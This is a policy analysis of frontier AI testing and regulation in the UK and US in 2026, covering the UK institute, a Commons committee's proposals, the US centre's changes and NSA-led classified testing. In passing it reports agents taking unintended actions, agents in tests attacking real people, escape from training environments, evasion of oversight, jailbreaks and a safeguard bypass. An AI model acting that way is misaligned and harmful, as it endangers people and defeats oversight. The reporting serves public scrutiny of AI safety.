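The plan lapsed in 2026, and compulsory testing before release dropped out of the government's programme. When members of the Lords asked about AI legislation in July, the minister replied that the government was bringing forward a "regulation for growth Bill", according to Westminster Brief. The minister said the bill was meant to make regulation drive growth, and that the government used the institute to understand what new models could do.

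Accidents with AI agents over the summer brought the subject back to Parliament. On 7 September Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told MPs about incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and the institute itself in which agents had taken serious actions that their operators had not intended. The next day the MP Alex Sobel was due to present a bill to ban the development of superintelligent AI. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that the government would not support the bill but was exploring narrower measures against risks to national security. Later that month, in a letter to the Commons committee that oversees the business department, Narayan (2026) wrote that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, wrote that the government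 was struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover.

On 12 October, Narayan announced that the government would extend its use of frontier AI in cyber defence, after two pilots had helped to find and fix more than a thousand potential weaknesses in its systems. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the government would also explore changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and the wider rules around it, to protect essential services such as hospitals and utilities. These changes might cover AI systems that evade human oversight, and the reporting of serious incidents and near misses. The institute and the National Cyber Security Centre were working out how to respond to an emergency involving autonomous agents. The government also promised to support AI verification, which means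 checking developers' claims about how they built and tested a system.

Most of this was work on possible rules, and none of it required developers to hand over models before release. Reporting near misses would still be valuable, because testers usually see a model for a few weeks, while reports would show how it behaves over months of real use, including in cases no evaluator had thought to test.

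In his speech that day, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) compared the present with the Industrial Revolution. Parliament had passed laws to protect children in factories, but they achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 Parliament created a factory inspectorate, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. Narayan argued that governments need expert institutions as well as laws. The comparison also works against his policy, because the four inspectors could enter mills and enforce the law there, whereas the institute cannot enter anything without an invitation, even though it has more than a hundred technical experts by Narayan's count.

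A more forceful measure may have followed within days. On 24 October, Smith (2026) reported in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the government had tabled a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith says it would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. This could end the institute's dependence on goodwill, but much would depend on when ministers could use the power. A power to inspect a company whose system threatens a hospital is much narrower than a rule that every frontier model must be tested before it goes on sale.

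### The committee's ten gaps

The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee began its own inquiry the day after Narayan's speech. According to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), it first questioned former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns. It then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and finished by questioning the institute and senior officials. Five weeks later, on 18 November, the committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the fullest case so far for giving a British regulator power over frontier AI.

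The committee, which has Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat members, calls the institute's work "invaluable" and wants to protect both its talent and the voluntary cooperation that has made the work possible. But it says the institute "is not a regulator" and that cooperation cannot guarantee access to new models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the public assessment of a model differs from the company's own. Such a disagreement is the hardest of these for a voluntary system to handle. When the institute found weaknesses in GPT-5, OpenAI agreed that they needed fixing, but British law has no provision for a case in which the developer disagrees.

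The committee found ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. Comparing them with what the institute can already do shows how many of them better testing could close.

| Gap found by the committee | What the institute can do without new law |
|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harms or risk thresholds | Advise on where the danger begins |
| No statutory power to get access to models | Ask the developer |
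| No independent verification of safety claims | Check some claims about models it receives |
| Weak controls on training, containment and use inside the company before release | Advise the developer |
| No safety evidence required before release | Produce its own, if it has access in time |
| No mandatory incident reporting | Publish its own incidents and encourage others to |
| No power to restrict or halt deployment | Warn the developer and ministers |
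| Weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | Test open-weight models once they are available |
| Inadequate liability and redress | Nothing directly |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | Nothing directly |

The first gap affects most of the others. A regulator cannot fairly stop a model for being too dangerous until somebody has defined how much risk is acceptable, and a company cannot prepare safety evidence without knowing what the evidence has to show. The committee wants the government to make these decisions, with advice from researchers, and answer to Parliament for them. This division is sensible because evaluators can assess how much a chatbot would help a would-be poisoner, but they have no special authority to settle the political question of how much of that risk the public should accept in return for the chatbot's benefits.

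The fourth gap shows a weakness in testing before release. Developers use their strongest models internally for some time before selling them, including to write code for the next models. An agent that escapes from a company's training environment can do damage before any pre-release testing begins. A regulator that checked only finished products would act too late, so it would also need to set containment rules and be able to inspect how companies follow them.

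Timing matters just as much for open-weight models, because nobody can recall downloaded copies. The committee was especially concerned about Chinese ones, which are cheap, easy to adopt and hard to control after release. The institute can test such a model as soon as it is released, but a regulator would have to act before release, against a company with little reason to obey a British order. The committee admits that most leading developers are in the United States and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction. A British regulator might have more success with the cloud companies that host open models in Britain and the businesses that build products on them.

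The regulator that the committee wants would fill these gaps. It would need to be able to demand models and safety evidence, verify what companies tell it, receive incident reports, inspect containment, and restrict or halt a deployment. The committee would keep it separate from the institute, and the two principles already mentioned support that choice. Enforcement might damage the cooperation that the institute depends on, and people who answer to Parliament should decide what risk is acceptable.

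The committee did not expect a regulator to be enough. It proposed combining targeted rules with a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights with remedies, criminal penalties for misusing models to do harm, and an international convention. The duty to prevent harm could matter a great deal because AI changes fast and specific rules cover only the dangers that the authorities foresee. A general duty would oblige developers to look for dangers themselves, and a regulator could act against a developer that ignored a new danger even if no rule mentioned it.

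### Should the institute enforce the rules itself?

Instead of creating a new body, ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, has proposed turning the institute into an independent regulator with authority to set and enforce safety standards for frontier models. The PoliticsHome article also called for giving the institute a statutory footing and regulatory powers. The proposal is attractive because the institute already has the experts, software and working relationships that a new regulator would take years to acquire.

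The main objection to letting the institute fine developers is that it might lose its relationships with them, since they would probably be less candid. But a separate regulator protects this candour only if the institute keeps some of what it learns to itself. If it had to pass on everything, companies would treat the two as one body, and if it passed on nothing, the regulator would not know what it had found. Parliament could choose a rule between these extremes, perhaps requiring the institute to report any finding that crossed a danger threshold set in advance, but letting it keep ordinary faults confidential if the developer fixed them promptly. This would work only once somebody had set the thresholds, which are the first gap the committee identified.

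Even then, companies would probably cooperate less, because they would know that the findings they would most like to discuss privately, those above the threshold, were going to a regulator. A law that guaranteed access would make up for some of this loss, since the institute would no longer need a developer's goodwill to see a model. It might still need that goodwill to learn where the developer's engineers thought the weak points were.

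Another objection is that the institute's roles would conflict. It already advises the prime minister, helps to write international standards and tests models. If it also licensed them, it would have a reason to defend its earlier judgements. If it cleared a model in March and disturbing evidence emerged in June, its staff would have to decide whether their own tests had missed something, with their reputation at stake. In an accident in July 2026, agents in the institute's own tests attacked real people, so the worry is not just theoretical. An institute with enforcement powers would have to police itself, whereas a separate regulator could inspect the institute's laboratories as well as the companies'.

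Keeping the regulator separate from the institute also has drawbacks, the largest of which is the demand for technical staff. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call the institute's technical staff its most critical asset and warn against overstretching them. A regulator that recruited its own evaluators might weaken the institute without becoming good at testing. It would do better to commission tests from the institute and employ a few specialists who can tell a strong evaluation from a weak one, because with no technical staff it would have to accept whatever the institute or the company told it.

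A separate regulator would also add delay. If the institute took three weeks to test a model and the regulator then took six weeks to decide, the developer would wait nine weeks. By the institute's measurements, the length of cyber tasks that leading models can finish doubles every five months, so it would grow by about a third in that time. Criminals could get a comparable model elsewhere while British defenders waited for this one. A statute could shorten the wait by letting the regulator follow the tests as they happen and by setting a deadline for its decision. In urgent cases, a serious finding by the institute could trigger a short automatic pause while the regulator considered the evidence.

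A separate regulator is the better option if it is small, buys its testing from the institute and has to decide quickly. Most of the disadvantages of separation come from building a second laboratory or an open-ended procedure, and Parliament can avoid both. The disadvantages of a merged body are harder to avoid, because no statute can make a company comfortable confiding in an organisation that may punish it. That judgement would change if companies stopped confiding in the institute anyway, since separation would then protect little candour. The White House's request in September showed how quickly access can disappear, although Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that it returned after 17 days. The European Union has already combined testing and regulation in its AI Office, so Britain should soon have evidence of how a merged body works in practice.

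### The government's answer so far

The government normally has two months to reply to a select committee report, so its formal response to *Guardrails for growth* would be due in January 2027. Ministers have already responded publicly to much of the report, though they have not all given the same answers.

Prime Minister Andy Burnham responded warmly to Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, setting out his four principles for the G20 on 30 November. Byrne published the exchange as Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Burnham wants people to be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene, developers to report incidents rapidly, independent experts to check how developers manage risks, possibly from inside the companies, and AI to serve good ends. Byrne said these principles echoed many of the committee's own. They cover incident reporting and verification fairly directly,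 but they are proposals for an international agreement, and Burnham did not say who in Britain would have the power to stop a release. Byrne also pointed out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about its use of AI to keep AI safe, and asked whether the companies would really accept such principles. Burnham replied that he had spoken to the leading companies and that some people in them thought intervention was needed.

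On 5 December Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, told the Doha Forum that developers should give independent researchers access to advanced models before commercial release, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). She wanted this to become an established requirement, as safety assessment is for aircraft and medicines, and to apply to open-weight models too. She contrasted more than £2 trillion a year of worldwide spending on AI with £80 million for the UK institute, a ratio of 25,000 to one. The comparison illustrates how small the public effort is, though it is a little unfair because a tester does not need to match what companies spend on data centres.

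Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected compulsory testing on the BBC the following day. According to EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026), he said that Britain relies on sector-based oversight and on the most advanced systems built in the United States, and that it should avoid measures that make those systems harder to get. He also said that no single country could pass an effective law, according to Constantin's *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (2026).

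Reynolds is right that a British law could not slow the development of AI in California or Shenzhen. But the committee's proposals are also meant to protect people in Britain from what companies release here, and a country can set conditions for selling products in its own market without controlling how they are developed. His warning about access is the stronger argument. British organisations mostly get advanced AI through subscriptions and cloud services, as Business Quarter points out, so a developer that delayed its British launch would affect many industries at once, including defenders who need strong models to find weaknesses in their own systems. The likelihood of a delay depends on how long testing takes and how much the company earns in Britain. The warning applies equally to a separate regulator and to an institute with new powers, since developers would care about the wait and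 the risk of refusal whichever body was responsible.

His position also appears to conflict with the clause that Smith reported in October. The two are compatible if the clause is for emergencies and Reynolds was ruling out only routine tests before release. In that case Britain could compel an AI company to give it access after a threat had appeared, but would still need the company's agreement before then. For now the government is focusing on a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during its G20 presidency in 2027. Burnham has kept open the option of introducing protections at home before those negotiations finish.

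## The US centre for AI testing under two administrations

American officials can rename or redirect the US centre without passing a law, as British ministers can with their institute. British ministers have mostly used that freedom to give their institute more money and a larger role, whereas the US centre has had three names in three years and lost two directors in about three months in 2026. The US government caused these difficulties, not the developers the centre tests, so the centre's history is a good case for judging whether an assessor can stay independent when it exists at the executive's discretion.

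### A centre without a statute

The Biden administration announced the centre in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Commerce Department set it up inside NIST. Because no law created it, a later commerce secretary could change its name, mission or leadership without asking Congress.

Its access to models also depended on consent. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each signed an agreement giving the institute access to major new models before and after release. According to NIST, the institute also tested a model jointly with its British counterpart before deployment. These voluntary arrangements have lasted better than almost anything else about the centre. In July 2026, after a change of president and a change of name, it was still testing versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models with the outer safety filters switched off, as described in the technical notes to CAISI's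 *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

### Dean Ball's case for federal testing

The institute first came under threat on the day Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, when the government's personnel office suggested that agencies consider firing "probationary" employees, mostly recent hires, who were easy to dismiss. Nearly all of the young institute's staff were probationary, as the policy writer Dean Ball pointed out in Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute*. The administration later clarified that it was not ordering the firings, and the institute survived. Ball, who went on to advise the Trump White House on AI, responded to the threat by arguing that the government should keep the institute and give it more money.

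Ball thought the Biden administration had stretched "AI safety" to cover everything from biased algorithms to human extinction, which made the subject partisan and impossible to act on. But the institute's staff mostly worried about catastrophes, and Ball had found nothing in their publications that pushed a progressive agenda. He considered it obvious that a government should know whether a model could help someone spread a disease or launch a large cyber attack.

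Ball responded to people who called such dangers science fiction by citing the developers' own documents. OpenAI had just written that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats. Anthropic had written that there was a substantial probability its next model would need stricter safeguards. Ball argued that anyone who dismissed the danger had to explain why both companies were wrong or lying.

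Ball also liked that the institute had no regulatory powers, which removed most of his worries about it. He imagined a wider but still voluntary role for it. Suppose a hospital's technology chief wants to automate patient records. Official guidance may require the hospital to do a good job and report how it will do so, without defining a good job. With well-made tests, the hospital could learn how reliable the product is, and regulators could write rules in measurable terms. Ball thought the institute could publish the tools and guidelines that others needed, though he did not expect it to write tests for every industry.

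This is a convincing argument for a federal ability to test, but it deals less with protecting the testers from the government that employs them. Ball accepted that the administration might close the institute, as long as it kept the same capability elsewhere without a gap. Moving the work could preserve the expertise but change who sees the results, and access to the results became the main issue in 2026.

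### From safety to competition with China

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Robertson reported in *US removes ‘safety’ from AI Safety Institute* that the centre would turn away from overall safety and "ensure US dominance" of AI standards. Stanciuc (2026) described the change in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* as part of a wider effort to loosen federal oversight.

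Trump's AI Action Plan then gave the centre the new tasks of publishing evaluations of frontier models from China and assessing the adoption of foreign AI, the state of international competition and possible foreign influence through AI systems. After it was renamed, the centre also did some of what Ball had hoped for. According to NIST, it agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, evaluate AI products, and it issued guidance on the statistics of testing.

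NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published on 30 September 2025, was the first large evaluation of Chinese models. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Agents built on the most secure DeepSeek model were, on average, 12 times more likely than the leading American ones to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. When testers used a common jailbreak, a technique for defeating a model's refusals, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Lutnick presented the results as a commercial victory, saying that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous.

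That statement exposed the centre to criticism that its evaluations serve trade policy. Critics can also point out that, according to MeriTalk, the government that ordered the tests of Chinese models was considering sanctions against Chinese AI firms by July 2026, over allegations that they had copied abilities from American models. They can also cite the centre's report on GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which includes the company's revenue and stock-market value, although neither has any bearing on whether the model is safe.

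### How the centre tested DeepSeek V4 Pro

Political motives for ordering a test don't make its results wrong. CAISI (2026) published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May 2026, with enough detail to judge the method. The centre ran this open-weight model on cloud servers of its own choosing and tested it on nine benchmarks in five fields: cyber attack, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

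They combined the scores using a statistical method from school examinations. The method treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)), so a model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results.

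The centre scores models on a scale where 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time. The centre put V4 Pro level with GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own figures had suggested a lag of only two months.

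Much of this disagreement comes from the choice of tests. V4 Pro beat Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics benchmarks and one of the two science benchmarks, but lost clearly on three others.

| Benchmark | What it tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Solving security puzzles | 32% | 46% |
| PortBench | Rewriting software in another language | 44% | 60% |
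| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 46% | 63% |

The centre gave each of the five fields equal weight, so the single abstract-reasoning benchmark counted for as much as the three mathematics benchmarks together. Different weights would have produced a different lag. Outsiders cannot check PortBench, because the centre built it and keeps it private. The centre also estimated V4 Pro's score on the security puzzles from only some of the tasks.

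The centre had good reasons for its choices, though. A developer can train a model on public test questions, deliberately or by accident, and private tests are the usual protection against this. The centre committed to its benchmarks beforehand, whereas DeepSeek chose which results to advertise. The evaluators also reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that they were running the model properly.

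The centre's conclusions do not read like propaganda either, since some favour Chinese models. In 2025 it found DeepSeek's models more expensive to use than a comparable American one, but in 2026 it found DeepSeek's V4 Pro cheaper than its nearest American rival on five of seven benchmarks. It later called GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and judged its cyber skills similar to those of an American model released four months earlier. The UK institute, which has no stake in American trade policy, similarly estimated that leading open models lag by four to seven months on cyber tasks.

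The case that politics influences what the centre tests and how cabinet officials present its work is therefore much stronger than the case that politics influences the measurements themselves. That influence still matters because accurate reports on one country's products can mislead buyers if nobody publishes the same tests of their competitors.

### Two directors gone by July

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, as the centre's director and replaced him within days. A Commerce official told Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, that the department had decided to go in a different direction, and other sources said that Burns was still being onboarded. But according to unnamed sources in a Washington Post report, quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After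 Just Four Days* (2026), Burns started on a Monday and the White House pushed him out that Thursday because officials were concerned that he had worked at Anthropic, which was then in a bitter dispute with the administration.

If the Post's sources are right, the reason is more troubling than the speed. An evaluator who recently worked for a developer may have a conflict of interest when testing that developer's models. Rules can deal with this by keeping the evaluator out of those tests, and the UK institute has built much of its expertise by hiring from the companies. A government that rejects candidates because it is quarrelling with their former employer is applying a political test. It also gives evaluators a reason to be harsh towards companies the government dislikes, which would distort findings just as leniency towards companies it favours would.

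Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in Trump's first term, took over as director and stayed for about three months. On 20 July a Commerce spokesperson confirmed his resignation to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and another said that Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, would also act as the centre's director. An unnamed Commerce official said Fall's appointment had always been temporary. The department expected to announce a new director within weeks, but in early November the centre still had no permanent head.

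Raman became director of NIST only on 30 June and has a large measurement agency to run. Even if he has the time, an acting head of the centre is poorly placed to resist pressure from above.

### The reported halt to publication

The evidence for the most serious blow to the centre's independence comes largely from unnamed sources. On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal, citing several people familiar with the matter, reported that the administration had told the centre to stop publishing reports on the abilities of leading AI models, according to Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), a short summary by a news tracker, names Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, among the officials responsible.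 According to that summary, the halt was to last until the government had put into effect a 2 June executive order that set up classified testing of models' cyber abilities.

An official letter from Ted Budd, a Republican senator, published on 26 June (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), does not confirm the order, because Budd was relying on the same newspaper report. He supported the security agencies' new role, but asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to let the centre work alongside the agencies and publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that outside researchers build on the centre's findings and that its work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products.

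By August, members of Congress were asking about the silence. An Associated Press report in November, carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), overstated it by saying that the centre had "stopped publishing its research". CAISI (2026) released its findings on GLM-5.2 on 17 July, more than five weeks after the reported order. It has since listed work on a newer Z.ai model and is taking public comments until February 2027 on draft guidance for measuring how much AI helps people with a task.

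It also published a joint test with the UK institute on 23 July.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had launched a week earlier and planned to release for download within days. Evaluators tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, but it completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts. Defenders could use this warning because it came before anyone could download the model.

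All these evaluations concern Chinese models, so the order, if it exists as described, seems to cover American ones. The public may have lost less than the headlines suggest, because the model evaluations that NIST lists between the 2025 renaming and June 2026 were also of Chinese models, including CAISI's test of Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. Readers will not find a report on a new American model in its own right, but some American results still come out as points of comparison. In the GLM-5.2 report, Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57% on a test of writing software attacks, GPT-5.5 41% and GLM-5.2 21%.

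Part of this imbalance has an innocent explanation. Anyone can download an open-weight Chinese model and repeat the tests, so a published report reveals few secrets. American developers share unreleased models in confidence, and a detailed account of their capabilities might help an attacker. But this would justify only leaving out sensitive details, not withholding everything, and Britain's institute has published an evaluation of Mythos under similar constraints.

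### Closer to the White House

On 29 September Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). By mid-October the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The order probably explains the new name, which is little evidence of any change in the centre's work.

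The change in who directs the staff matters more, but the evidence for it is weaker. On 12 October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that three senior officials from the centre would answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. An unnamed White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. An unnamed Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to help manage the centre. That would mean the White House's role began around April, when Burns arrived and left, and before the reported halt to publication. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions.

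If the reports are right, one of the two new supervisors assigned to the centre's senior staff in October left within six weeks. The White House confirmed on 19 November that Cairncross was leaving, according to Inquisitr's *Sean Cairncross exits cyber director role* (2026), and the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, took over his post on an acting basis.

Critics of the move fear that officials will alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, told the Associated Press that she hoped such institutions would have nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. Others expect the centre to gain prominence, and perhaps money, from being closer to the president.

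The centre needs more money. It receives $10 million a year, the same as when it opened, and the Associated Press puts this at about an eighth of the UK institute's budget. If a specialist costs $250,000 a year in pay and overheads, the whole budget would cover 40 people and leave nothing for computing. The UK institute has more than a hundred technical experts. In funding, the US centre is closer to South Korea's institute, which has six evaluators, than to the UK's, although it can draw on other federal agencies for help. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more funding and support.

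The UK's experience gives some support to the hopeful view. The UK institute's closeness to the prime minister has brought it influence, and its funding has grown. Burnham also used that closeness to ask the institute's directors to publish their warning about AI outpacing human control. In Washington, however, greater White House involvement has coincided with less publication and no reported increase in the budget.

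None of these reports describes an altered finding, which is what critics fear most, but there is an incentive to soften findings. In September Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. A finding that one of them had failed to police itself would embarrass the White House as well as the company, and the evaluators who made it would be reporting to White House officials. Even if those officials rewrote nothing, evaluators who expect an unwelcome result to cause trouble may choose a gentler test or vaguer wording, and outsiders could not detect the difference without seeing the underlying data.

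### What legal protection could have prevented

Members of Congress have proposed establishing the centre in law. A founding statute, a director with a fixed term and a duty to publish would each have helped with different problems in the centre's history.

| Event | Founding statute | Fixed-term director | Duty to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 change of mission | Yes, if it defined the mission | Unlikely | No |
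| Removal of Burns | No | Perhaps | No |
| Resignation of Fall | No | No | No |
| Reported halt to publication | Not by itself | Perhaps | Largely |
| Staff answering to the White House | Partly | Partly | No |
| Small budget | Not by itself | No | No |

If the centre's mission had been fixed in law, Lutnick would have needed Congress to change its focus from safety to competition with China. A statute could also have required the centre's staff to answer to its director and not to anyone in the White House. An informal arrangement might have bypassed that rule, but the staff would have had a legal reason to refuse.

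The law gives much weaker protection to individuals. The National Science Board oversees the National Science Foundation, a federal agency that funds research. The board exists by statute and its members serve six-year terms, but in April 2026 Trump reportedly fired all of them. One dismissed member put the number at 22, according to CBS News' *Trump administration fires independent board overseeing National Science Foundation* (2026). AIP's *The Week of April 27, 2026* (2026), a science policy newsletter, noted that the news came from members who had received emails and that the White House had made no formal announcement.

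A fixed term for the centre's director would face a constitutional problem too. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not stop the president from dismissing the single head of a consumer-finance regulator at will. Courts might allow protection for a director who only runs tests and cannot issue binding orders, but Congress could not rely on that. A fixed term also might not have protected Burns if he was still joining when the department changed its mind. It would have been most useful in June, when a director with several years left to serve could have objected openly to an order to stop publishing.

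A duty to publish would have addressed that order most directly, but its value would depend on the exceptions. Congress would have to let the centre withhold details that could help an attacker, and an administration could stretch a broad national security exception to cover whole reports. A tighter rule might require the centre to name every model it tests and publish a headline result within 60 days, or state who withheld it and on what grounds. If the rule covered American and foreign models alike, it would also answer much of the criticism about trade policy.

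Officials may resist even a clear duty to disclose information. In September 2026 the administration reached an agreement with the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for documents under the Freedom of Information Act. The administration then declined to hand over key documents about its voluntary testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. But anyone can see when an agency misses a publication deadline, and Congress or a court can ask why. By contrast, the public learned about the instructions to the centre's staff only because officials talked to reporters.

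## Classified testing led by the US National Security Agency

The reported halt to the US centre's publications was to last until a new system of classified testing began. President Trump created that system on 2 June 2026 by signing Executive Order 14409, which gives the National Security Agency (NSA) the leading role. The NSA intercepts foreign communications, breaks codes and protects the government's secret networks, so it knows far more about hacking than any AI safety institute. It also works in secret and is part of the Pentagon, which wants to use the models.

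### What the order requires

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave three departments 60 days to build a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The departments were the Treasury, the Pentagon acting through the NSA, and Homeland Security acting through its cyber-defence agency, CISA. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model has reached it, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others from the Pentagon.

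NIST, which houses the US centre, has a much smaller role. The three departments must consult it while they design the tests, but it is not among the bodies the NSA's director must consult about a particular model. The order does not mention the US centre.

The rest of the process is voluntary. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building is covered. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure and need time to fix their systems. The developer and the government choose these partners together. The 30 days end when the partners get the model. For example, the government might have the model throughout September, the partners might get it in October, and the public might get it in November.

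An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. Trump rejected it hours before a planned signing, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026). David Sacks, a White House adviser, called the cut a "game changer" because companies could now take part without delaying their releases. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, warned that the review might be too short to find some risks, and that major developers might decline to take part.

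Developers cannot decline the label itself. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, pointed out that the NSA applies it using a classified benchmark that companies cannot see or contest. The label carries no legal duty, though, because the order bars reading its testing section as authority for mandatory licensing. PBS's *Trump signs executive order* reported that the White House also insisted it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models". But under the order, agencies keep any powers they already have under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one ten days later.

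### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports of sensitive technology, ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two models it had launched days before, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), filed in the nonprofit's lawsuit for records of the testing system. American export law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export. The order therefore applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Siddiqui's *The US government just forced Anthropic to pull its most advanced AI* (2026). To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone.

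Protect Democracy says the bureau had never before used its export powers to control access to a model. Anthropic said at first that the government had given it no specific details of the security concern, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Disables Top-Tier AI Models After US Order Limiting Foreign Access* (2026). AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reports that by the end of the month Anthropic had traced the concern to a report by security researchers at Amazon, its main cloud provider. The researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards that let the model discover software flaws and potentially exploit them.

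If Anthropic's account is right, the government's most forceful action against an AI model began with a private company's finding. The NSA's benchmark was not due for another seven weeks. Anthropic also argued that the weakness was minor and that competing models such as GPT-5.5 shared it. A testing body could have checked this by trying the same bypass on both models, giving them the same software to search, and counting the exploitable flaws each found. If the counts had been similar, there would have been little reason to ban one company's models and leave the other's on sale.

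The bureau lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Fable 5 returned to general use, but Mythos 5 was at first available only to government-approved American organisations. At least one foreign body, the UK institute, was testing Mythos 5 by late July. OpenAI avoided a ban by agreeing on 26 June to limit its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to government-approved customers for a time. It released the model publicly in July.

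After these events, a company deciding whether to volunteer a model for testing knows that the Commerce Department can take its product off the market in an afternoon. This is a much stronger threat than the possibility of a law, which British ministers have left open to encourage cooperation. It may persuade more companies to take part but make them less willing to reveal a weakness, since the bureau acted against Anthropic over a weakness of this sort.

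The government may have used its influence more often than the public knows. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported on 6 December that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models", and that the NSA's reviews in some ways resembled a secret system of regulation. The article does not name the models. If it is right, officials have used requests to get much of what the order denies them the authority to require.

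### The framework completed in August

The departments finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline, according to a White House official cited in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Three days later, the White House went over it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft (Forlini, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). Nvidia staff also attended (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). Companies that were not invited did not learn what was in the framework.

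On 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had still not published the framework. Days later, Protect Democracy obtained 132 pages from the White House science office, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reported that nearly everything of interest was blacked out. On 30 October, the national cyber director's office withheld all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages.

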